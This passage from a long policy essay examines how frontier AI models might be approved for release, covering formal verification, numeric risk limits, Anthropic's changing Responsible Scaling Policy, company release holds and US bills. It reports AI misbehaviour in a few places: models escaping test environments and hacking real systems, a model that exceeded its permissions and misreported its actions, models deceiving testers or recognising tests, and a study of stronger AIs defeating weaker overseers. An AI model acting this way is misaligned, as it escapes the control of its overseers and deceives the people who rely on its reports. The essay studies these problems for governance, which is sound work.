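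Their conclusion still holds for now, but for a different reason. Nobody knows how often the tools miss deception, so finding none is only weak evidence that a model is honest. A regulator can already use interpretability findings as grounds to refuse a model, but not yet to justify releasing one.

### A proof about a model of the world

A proof can support a much stronger claim than a test, as a simple example shows. Suppose a controller checks the temperature of a room once a minute and removes a tenth of any deviation from the target. Draughts and sunshine then change the temperature by at most 0.1 degrees. If the room starts within 1 degree of the target, its deviation after one minute is at most

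0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 degree.

The same calculation applies to every later minute, so the room will never be more than 1 degree off. The proof covers infinitely many minutes, which no test could do. But if somebody opens a window and the draughts add as much as 0.2 degrees a minute, the deviation can climb towards 2 degrees. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about draughts is no longer true.

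*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), whose co-authors include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, proposes the same structure for AI. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts besides the AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, as the assumption about draughts does in the example. A safety specification states what must not happen, such as a deviation of more than 1 degree. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on a probability, that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

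For example, an AI might plan the output of a country's power stations. The world model would cover demand, the capacity of the lines and the chance that a generator fails. The specification might limit how much the plan could raise the probability of a blackout, compared with doing nothing. A "gatekeeper" program would let the plan through only if it came with a computer-checkable proof that it met the specification. The AI that wrote the plan could be as opaque as any other model, because the gatekeeper would check the plan itself.

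The world model should cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Engineers can attempt this for a power grid. For a chatbot that talks to millions of people, the effects that matter include what those people do with its advice. Nobody has a reliable model of that, or a formal definition of deception that would fit every conversation. So proof is better suited to permitting a particular use than to clearing a general-purpose model for release. Konrad and colleagues also want permission to apply to particular uses.

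### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known proof about a real program concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls a computer's memory and decides what other programs may do, so a fault in it can compromise everything else. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's code does only what its written specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, this means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes.

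| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines |
| Work on the kernel | About 2 person-years |
| Work on the proof | About 20 person-years, including general tools that later projects could reuse |

The proof was about 23 times as long as the C code and took about ten times as much work as developing the kernel. Developing the proof also revealed 144 faults beyond the 16 that testing had found.

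Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumes the correctness of the hardware, the assembly code, the program that starts the kernel, and the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. An attacker can still exploit anything the proof does not describe. The seL4 proof did not cover timing, for instance, and in 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks, which extract secrets by timing a processor's operations.

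Even with these gaps, the proof was useful. In a US military research programme called HACMS, hired attackers tried to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter, but could not defeat the formally verified parts, which included seL4. A US security standard from the 1980s, the Orange Book, required formal verification at its highest level. But seL4 had a great advantage over a frontier model, because its designers knew what a kernel should do and could write it down in a few thousand lines.

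### Britain's gatekeeper programme changes direction

The UK government funded the most direct attempt to make the guaranteed-safe proposal usable. In 2024 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers. The programme would pay to develop the missing method that a release condition would need, and also try to persuade governments to require it.

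ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the agency planned to award £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine-learning part of the system. The agency funded a first phase in which up to five teams would prepare detailed proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says the agency cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. Ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that no team would have won.

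In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan for the programme from May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that let AI systems write and check proofs. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

The research continued after ARIA stopped working towards the release condition that had helped to justify it. This was probably a sensible use of the money, since secure software is valuable whether or not any government adopts gatekeepers. But it means a government that wanted to require gatekeepers in 2028 could not count on this programme to have produced one for frontier models.

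### Cheap proofs and the cost of a specification

Dalrymple's expectation about AI progress soon came true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total length. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year, that many lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. AI may write wordier proofs than people do, but the reduction in labor is still enormous.

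Another example came from mathematics in November. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) describes a proof of 17.4 million lines that six checking programs accepted. A regulator could therefore accept a proof too long for anyone to read, provided it trusts the checker and understands exactly what the proof establishes.

That last condition is the difficult one. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid but cannot detect that the statement it proves is the wrong one. Mathematicians have an easier task than regulators would, because most theorems have a short, agreed statement to compare with the file.

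The software proofs have limits of the same kind. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the programs will exit normally when started from 239 specified points with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. The proofs are valuable because attackers often use crashes and memory errors to break into systems, but a program that never crashes can still send a customer's data to the wrong person.

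In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but ARIA has reached a similar view. Ammann writes that trust will increasingly rest on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit carefully. AI can help draft these too. Somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable and whose interests the specification should protect, and the programme is funding research on how to make those decisions.

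### Putting a number on the loss of control

A law could instead set a numerical limit on risk and leave developers to find their own method. Russell has argued that developers should have to show that their systems' yearly risk of causing human extinction is below a stated level, such as one in 100 million. This provides a clear criterion for approval, which the superintelligence statement lacks.

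Testing alone could never show that a system meets this limit. By the 3/n rule, a regulator would need about 3 ÷ (1/100,000,000), or 300 million, years of operation without a catastrophe, and testers could not carry on after one. Running many copies at once would shorten a test for ordinary task failures, but not this one, because the limit applies to what happens to the world in a year, and there is only one world to observe.

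Nuclear engineers face a milder version of this problem. They break an accident into steps, such as a pipe bursting and the emergency pump then failing to start, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. If a pipe bursts once in a thousand years and the pump fails one time in a thousand, both happen about once in a million years, as long as the failures are independent. Each part fails often enough for engineers to measure it. With an AI that is trying to escape control, the failures are no longer independent, because the AI could look for a way to defeat all the safeguards at once.

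Tegmark has called on AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence. He named this number the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted to know, before the first atomic bomb test, the odds that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 2025 Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a first attempt. They modelled oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI, and measured how often language models of different abilities won four such games. When the AI had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale used in chess, which makes the stronger side roughly a ten-to-one favourite, the overseers succeeded 52% of the time in a debate but only 9% of the time in a war game.

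The result therefore depends heavily on which game most resembles real oversight, and perhaps none resembles it closely. Such a calculation could help a regulator reject a reckless plan, because a developer whose own figures show a large risk would have little defence, but it could not show that a risk is as low as one in 100 million.

Even an excellent mathematical argument would struggle to show that the yearly risk is within a limit of one in 100 million. Writing about the safety of particle colliders in 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a very low estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Suppose a developer proves that an AI system meets the limit, but there is a 1% chance that the specification or world model contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of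 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times the limit. To keep that added risk within the limit, the developer would have to show that the chance of such a mistake is no more than one in a million. By comparison, 13% of the machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem that their papers claimed.

Russell's number would therefore work as a ban today. Even a limit of one in a thousand, which is much too loose for a danger of this size, would have the same effect, because no developer of a superintelligence could now show that it meets that limit.

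## AI companies' own conditions for releasing models

AI companies have also set their own conditions for releasing models. An early and influential example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which since September 2023 has based each model's safeguards on what the model can do. The first version relied partly on safety tests that had not yet been invented, and Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times as its models improved faster than the tests.

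### A promise to write the test later

The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a summary written for the British government, placed the Claude models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company had not defined ASL-4 and above, which it considered "too far from present systems".

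Each level came with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. When Anthropic announced the policy, it did not yet know what the safeguards for ASL-4 were, but it promised to write them before it reached ASL-3. It warned that they might require "methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today", such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to take certain catastrophic actions.

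This condition made release depend on a method that Anthropic did not yet have. Anthropic imposed the condition on itself, judged for itself whether it had been met, and chose to pause by default. It also set itself a deadline for describing the method, while the superintelligence statement sets no such deadline for anyone.

### Why a company might commit before the test exists

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) recommends promises of this kind to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, gives their general form in a later paper: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if needed. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer would first have to stop novices from getting that help and thieves from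 stealing the model.

The proposal's main attraction, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published it, is that people don't have to agree on whether the major risks are imminent. Somebody who thinks no model will be able to help with such a weapon for thirty years can make the same promise as somebody who expects one next year, because the sceptic gives up almost nothing in the meantime. The promise also gives a company a reason to start the missing research early, since the company will have to stop if the capability arrives before the research is done.

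But an if-then commitment needs two tests, one to detect the capability and one to show that the safeguards are adequate. A developer needs the first to know when its promise applies, and the second to know what would allow it to continue once it has stopped. A promise that is easy to make while the danger is distant can also become very hard to keep once it applies.

### Looser tests and a dropped deadline

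Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It replaced the tests that the 2023 policy had specified in advance with a requirement to argue, with evidence, that a model was still far enough from each danger threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

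The first policy had also required a safety margin, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, between a model that passed the tests and the threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin. Its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure from the new version of the policy and carried on.

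Anthropic also changed one of the triggers. It had planned to require ASL-3 safeguards once a model could replicate itself and adapt without human help. The 2024 version instead made this ability a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. Anthropic no longer believed that the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, so the commitment added needless complexity. The same update added thresholds, including one for models that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and described safeguards for them. Anthropic was still working on the higher levels, but it no longer had to finish before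 its models reached ASL-3. Two months later it began treating a model as if it had reached ASL-3.

### A risk that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) described such cases as a "zone of ambiguity". Once its models passed most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high, since answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such trials finished.

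Anthropic took the cautious default and treated the doubt as a reason to act. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, AI filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It reports that it could do this alone and at "reasonable costs".

That month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, though it kept the commitment to pause. The earlier text had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of would-be attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. That is plausible, but Anthropic still relaxed part of a standard in the month the company first had to meet it.

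### The end of the promise to pause

By February 2026 the same kind of doubt affected tests of whether a model could automate AI research. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

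Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommended safeguards "unilaterally". The news site Firstpost reported that the company had confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and had blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

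Anthropic argues in the new policy that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would see the danger by this stage and coordinate a response, but they had not. It also doubts that one company could meet the higher requirements at all, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the strictest of its standards for protecting models from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic adds that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

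Anthropic still makes a limited promise to delay, in an appendix. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs.

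### Did Anthropic move the goalposts?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some now consider all safety commitments by AI companies worthless. Mowshowitz also asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the charge to the whole industry. It imagines that developers had promised in 2020 to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done such things or come close, so the post argues that companies should pause now. This is a little unfair, because it is easy to choose the right triggers after seeing what later models did. But the post is right that behaviour that sounds alarming in advance comes to seem ordinary once models show it and no disaster follows.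 Anthropic's change to the trigger for self-replication fits this pattern, although the company may well have been right about the risk.

Anthropic's own documents support part of the charge. The promise to pause appears in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy but not in version 3.0. Anthropic also removed the deadline for defining ASL-4 tests two months before it was due, which is the clearest case of changing a requirement before having to meet it. But the company wrote in 2023 that the policy would evolve, and it published every version with a list of changes. Those documents do not show it releasing a model that its rules at the time forbade. The lapses it has admitted are small, such as finishing one round of tests three days late.

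The more serious problem is when Anthropic withdrew the promise. The company says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where it might have been unable to comply without help from others. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is hard. This one led Anthropic to build better safeguards at ASL-3, where doing so proved manageable, but the company withdrew it before anyone could see whether it would hold under more difficult conditions.

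### The holds of autumn 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and that autumn it paused general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company did so because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

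Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January so that it had time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. But over the summer, models from several companies had escaped their test environments, and some had hacked into real systems.

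OpenAI had already cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model kept to what it had permission to do, and the other whether it reported its actions properly. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

| Hold | What has to improve | Acceptance criterion made public | Judge |
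|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Classifiers that block misuse | A higher standard for more capable models, with no figure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Security and alignment | The company must be "satisfied" with its progress by January, or it may extend the delay | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Keeping to authorised tasks and reporting actions honestly | A "bar" that the model "didn’t quite meet", with no pass mark | OpenAI |

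The phrase about the bar comes from OpenAI's confirmation of the decision, as reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Comparing a model with its predecessor is a practical way to decide, because a developer can run both on the same test without first settling how much deception is acceptable, but it cannot show that either model is safe. Because OpenAI gave no pass mark in September, outsiders cannot tell from the release of GPT-6.2 Astra alone whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed the bar.

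Anthropic has described its decision procedure in more detail. Under version 3.0 of its policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that competitors already pose, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to call for outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access to its models similar to what employees have. The policy lets outside reviewers publish their criticisms but not block a release.

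### Six weeks for one model, a few days for the danger

In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

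The AI Futures Project reached a very different figure. Using the group's model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate assumes that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can presumably keep improving their methods and existing models, then use what they learn when pretraining starts in January. The forecast depends heavily on how the group models AI research, and Lifland is highly uncertain about its related estimates of other delays.

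In the same model, a measure that sounds smaller would have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The effect is probably larger because the wait would recur with every new model, while the training delay happens once.

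Amodei compares one model's delay with the gaps between companies, whereas Lifland estimates how much later the danger will arrive. A company can therefore give up part of its lead without making the world much safer. But if Lifland is right about how much work continues during the delay, Anthropic may also be giving up less of its lead than six weeks suggests. Investors did not seem worried. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% after the announcement.

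A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, although the embedded evaluators might be able to. The company's staffing changes are harder to explain this way. It has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

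### What a company can and cannot promise itself

A company can act on its own conditions quickly and with knowledge that a regulator may not have. OpenAI's internal tests led it to cancel a launch planned for the following month. Anthropic restricted the use of a model within the company, which a law about public release would not cover. Both could act on evidence too vague to satisfy a court, whereas a regulator that blocked a product because it "didn't quite meet the bar" would have to specify the standard it was applying.

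One company's release conditions can also spread to others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. Amodei says he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, after which those companies take more interest in those practices. He concedes that this influence is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because it encourages rivals to race too and Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate".

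A company cannot bind itself against competitive pressure with its own release conditions, because it can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company does not have to publish a new version before the day it takes effect. Its remaining promise, to delay while it is ahead, no longer applies once it loses its lead, and Amodei says such leads rarely last more than a few months.

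*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. Anthropic largely agrees. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, now wants a US law that would let the government block models.

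## US proposals for approval by evaluations that are not yet written

OpenAI also asked Congress for a law on frontier models in a blueprint published in June 2026. The law would require the most capable models to go through an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which so far tests models only when developers volunteer them. CAISI would report its findings and recommend safeguards, but the government could not stop the developer from releasing the model.

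Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and asked what each provision would need to work. Most of the important ones need something that does not exist. The evaluations need agreed methods for measuring severe risks. The yearly audits need qualified auditors, whom CAISI would first have to certify and perhaps help to fund. OpenAI also wants the government to monitor recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors, but concedes that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it". The term "severe risk", which triggers several of the duties, also has no definition.

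Provisions for safety reports and whistleblower protection could start soon. Companies already publish reports that Congress could use as a template, and other industries have laws protecting whistleblowers. But these provisions would mostly show the government what a company had done, and CAISI would still have no accepted way to find out whether the model was safe.

### Cancelling state law before the federal tests work

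OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common core of three state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) and then to stop states from regulating the same risks. Congress can cancel state laws on the day it passes an act, but the federal tests would take years to develop. Khan worries that in the meantime the state laws would be gone and the federal system would not yet work.

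The delay could be long. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents they must report. OpenAI proposes displacing state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once the tests work or as soon as Congress has voted.

The danger is real but limited, because Congress could copy the duties and penalties in SB 53 into federal law so that they applied without a break. It could not copy a test for loss of control, because no state has one. The larger problem would be that states could not pass stronger laws while the evaluations were being written.

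The Great American AI Act, a House draft that appeared the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the federal tests took as long to write as the definition of a cyber incident did, the three years would end before the tests were ready. The provisions establishing CAISI also had an expiry date, according to the Cato Institute. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it overrode so much state law.

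In September, Senate negotiators were considering a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government block models and would override state AI laws. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged senators to let states go further than Congress. That view has since gained support. By early December there were three main frontier AI bills, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws.

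### Companies that help to write their own tests

OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its measures of recursive self-improvement (RSI) with frontier developers and others, and rely on figures the developers supply. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes. For example, if a benchmark counted the share of research projects that an AI completes without human help, a company whose staff clicked "approve" at each step would score zero, even if the AI did nearly all the work.

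Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies, because most of the experts work for them. The remedy would be to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and let CAISI decide the final wording. The agency would also need rules for staff who come from the companies they test and may hope to return. OpenAI's blueprint does not provide such rules.

The choice of testers raises a similar problem. OpenAI would have companies hire and pay private firms to do their yearly audits. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there are too many products for officials to assess, but there are only about five frontier developers. Khan therefore suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently.

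Supporters of private testing think competition would help. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is too hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules. He would rather have competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This could work well for frequent harms such as fraud, because a careless verifier would soon have a bad record. But it would work badly for catastrophes, because a verifier that approved 20 models, each with a 1% chance of causing one, would still have an 82% chance of a clean record (0.99^20).

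Some companies object to audits of either kind. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.

### What evaluators can measure in late 2026

Khan finds no agreed evaluation method for any of the blueprint's main risks. The problem is worst for loss of control and self-improvement, which have no accepted measurement. The evaluators' results this year are consistent with this, and also show that testers are much better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out.

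| Risk | What a test can show now | What it cannot yet show |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model broke into a particular test system | It could not break into others |
| Biological weapons | The model saves experts time on related exercises | How much it would help someone to make a weapon |
| Automated AI research | The model completes certain long software tasks | The limit of what it can do |
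| Loss of control | The model disobeyed or deceived in particular tests | How often it would do so in real use |

Cyberattacks are the easiest to measure because a break-in either works or fails. When Anthropic and METR tested the Claude models, they encountered the gaps in the table's other rows, including a biology trial with ambiguous results and tests that the models recognised as tests.

Real incidents, such as the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026, can also justify stopping a model, but a year without one would not show that the next model is safe.

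A law can therefore rely on today's tests if it lets officials block a model when they find evidence of danger, but mostly not if it requires evidence of safety before release.

### California's positive safety determination

California's legislature considered a bill of the stricter kind in 2024. SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping to create a weapon that could kill many people.

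No test could establish this for a model that did not yet exist, but the bill still allowed a developer that could not make the determination to train the model under extra safeguards, including the means to shut it down. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers made the determination themselves and certified it to a state agency under penalty of perjury.

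Legislators dropped the determination as they amended the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended version in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but its 2026 blueprint leaves the decision to release with the developer.

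Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives Anthropic's reasons for favouring transparency in those years. Nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Published safety reports would gradually supply the evidence for a better law. By June 2026, when he wrote the essay, Amodei thought it was time for that law. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments that spring.

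### Five designs and their defaults

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before an aviation regulator lets them fly. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it determined, based on the tests, that the risk was unacceptable. However, Butler and Finelli showed that testing could not establish the reliability required of aviation software, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

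*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a much weaker proposal, a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. Evaluators could certify themselves, which Bullock expected to produce competition for the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, it would have to persuade a federal court, which would be required to consider the harm of blocking the model but not the harm of releasing it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs later said the company would revise the part about state laws and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

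The three bills before Congress in December all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Design | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | None; the developer decides |
| Anthropic's June proposal | A government agency or authorised private firms | Government may block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risk |
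| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary may also block them |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Government may block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

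Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties. Under it, the government could fine companies for violations and would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

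### One model and an unfinished test

To see how the laws differ, suppose each is fully in force when a developer submits a new model on 1 March 2029. Within a month, testers finish checking it for cyberattack and biological weapons risks and find nothing alarming. The test for loss of control will not be ready until December.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline. With a deadline of 90 days, the model could go on sale at the end of May, six months before anyone could test it for loss of control. If CAISI reported early on the risks it could measure, the model could go on sale sooner. Federal agencies would have to keep any model without a recognised evaluation off their own computers, even if the public was already using it.

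Anthropic's June proposal would probably lead to a release in the spring too. The third party would have to assess loss of control with whatever methods it had. Amodei does not say what should happen if those methods are inadequate. But the government could block the model only if it determined that the risk was unacceptable, and an unfinished test is not evidence of danger. If the December test revealed a problem, the government could reverse the release. Under the leaked October draft, it would first have to convince a court.

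The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market until the regulator approved it. That could take until December, or less time if the regulator accepted other evidence. This requirement protects the public if a deadline is missed, but not if the regulator approves a model without good grounds. Westover raised this objection to letting auditors decide on safety cases.

The outcome under the SAFE AI Act depends on how officials write the standards. If the standards require the model to pass a test for loss of control, it must wait until such a test exists. If they cover only what evaluators can already measure, the model can pass, although the Commerce Secretary could still block it. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the model would have no binding federal standard to meet, so it could go on sale unless the government had enough evidence of danger to stop it.

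Khan would replace OpenAI's automatic permission with a limited extension when CAISI runs late. That is sensible if the evaluators are busy, but it helps less if the test method does not exist. A second 90-day period would end in August, more than three months before the test would be ready. Congress would then face the same choice between letting the model be released untested and holding it back until the research is finished.

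A developer that may release its model after a missed deadline loses nothing if the test is late, and may even prefer the delay. Under the MONITOR Act, the same delay would cost the developer sales, so it would have a reason to help finish the test but also to press for an easy one.

### Who would write the tests, by when and with what money

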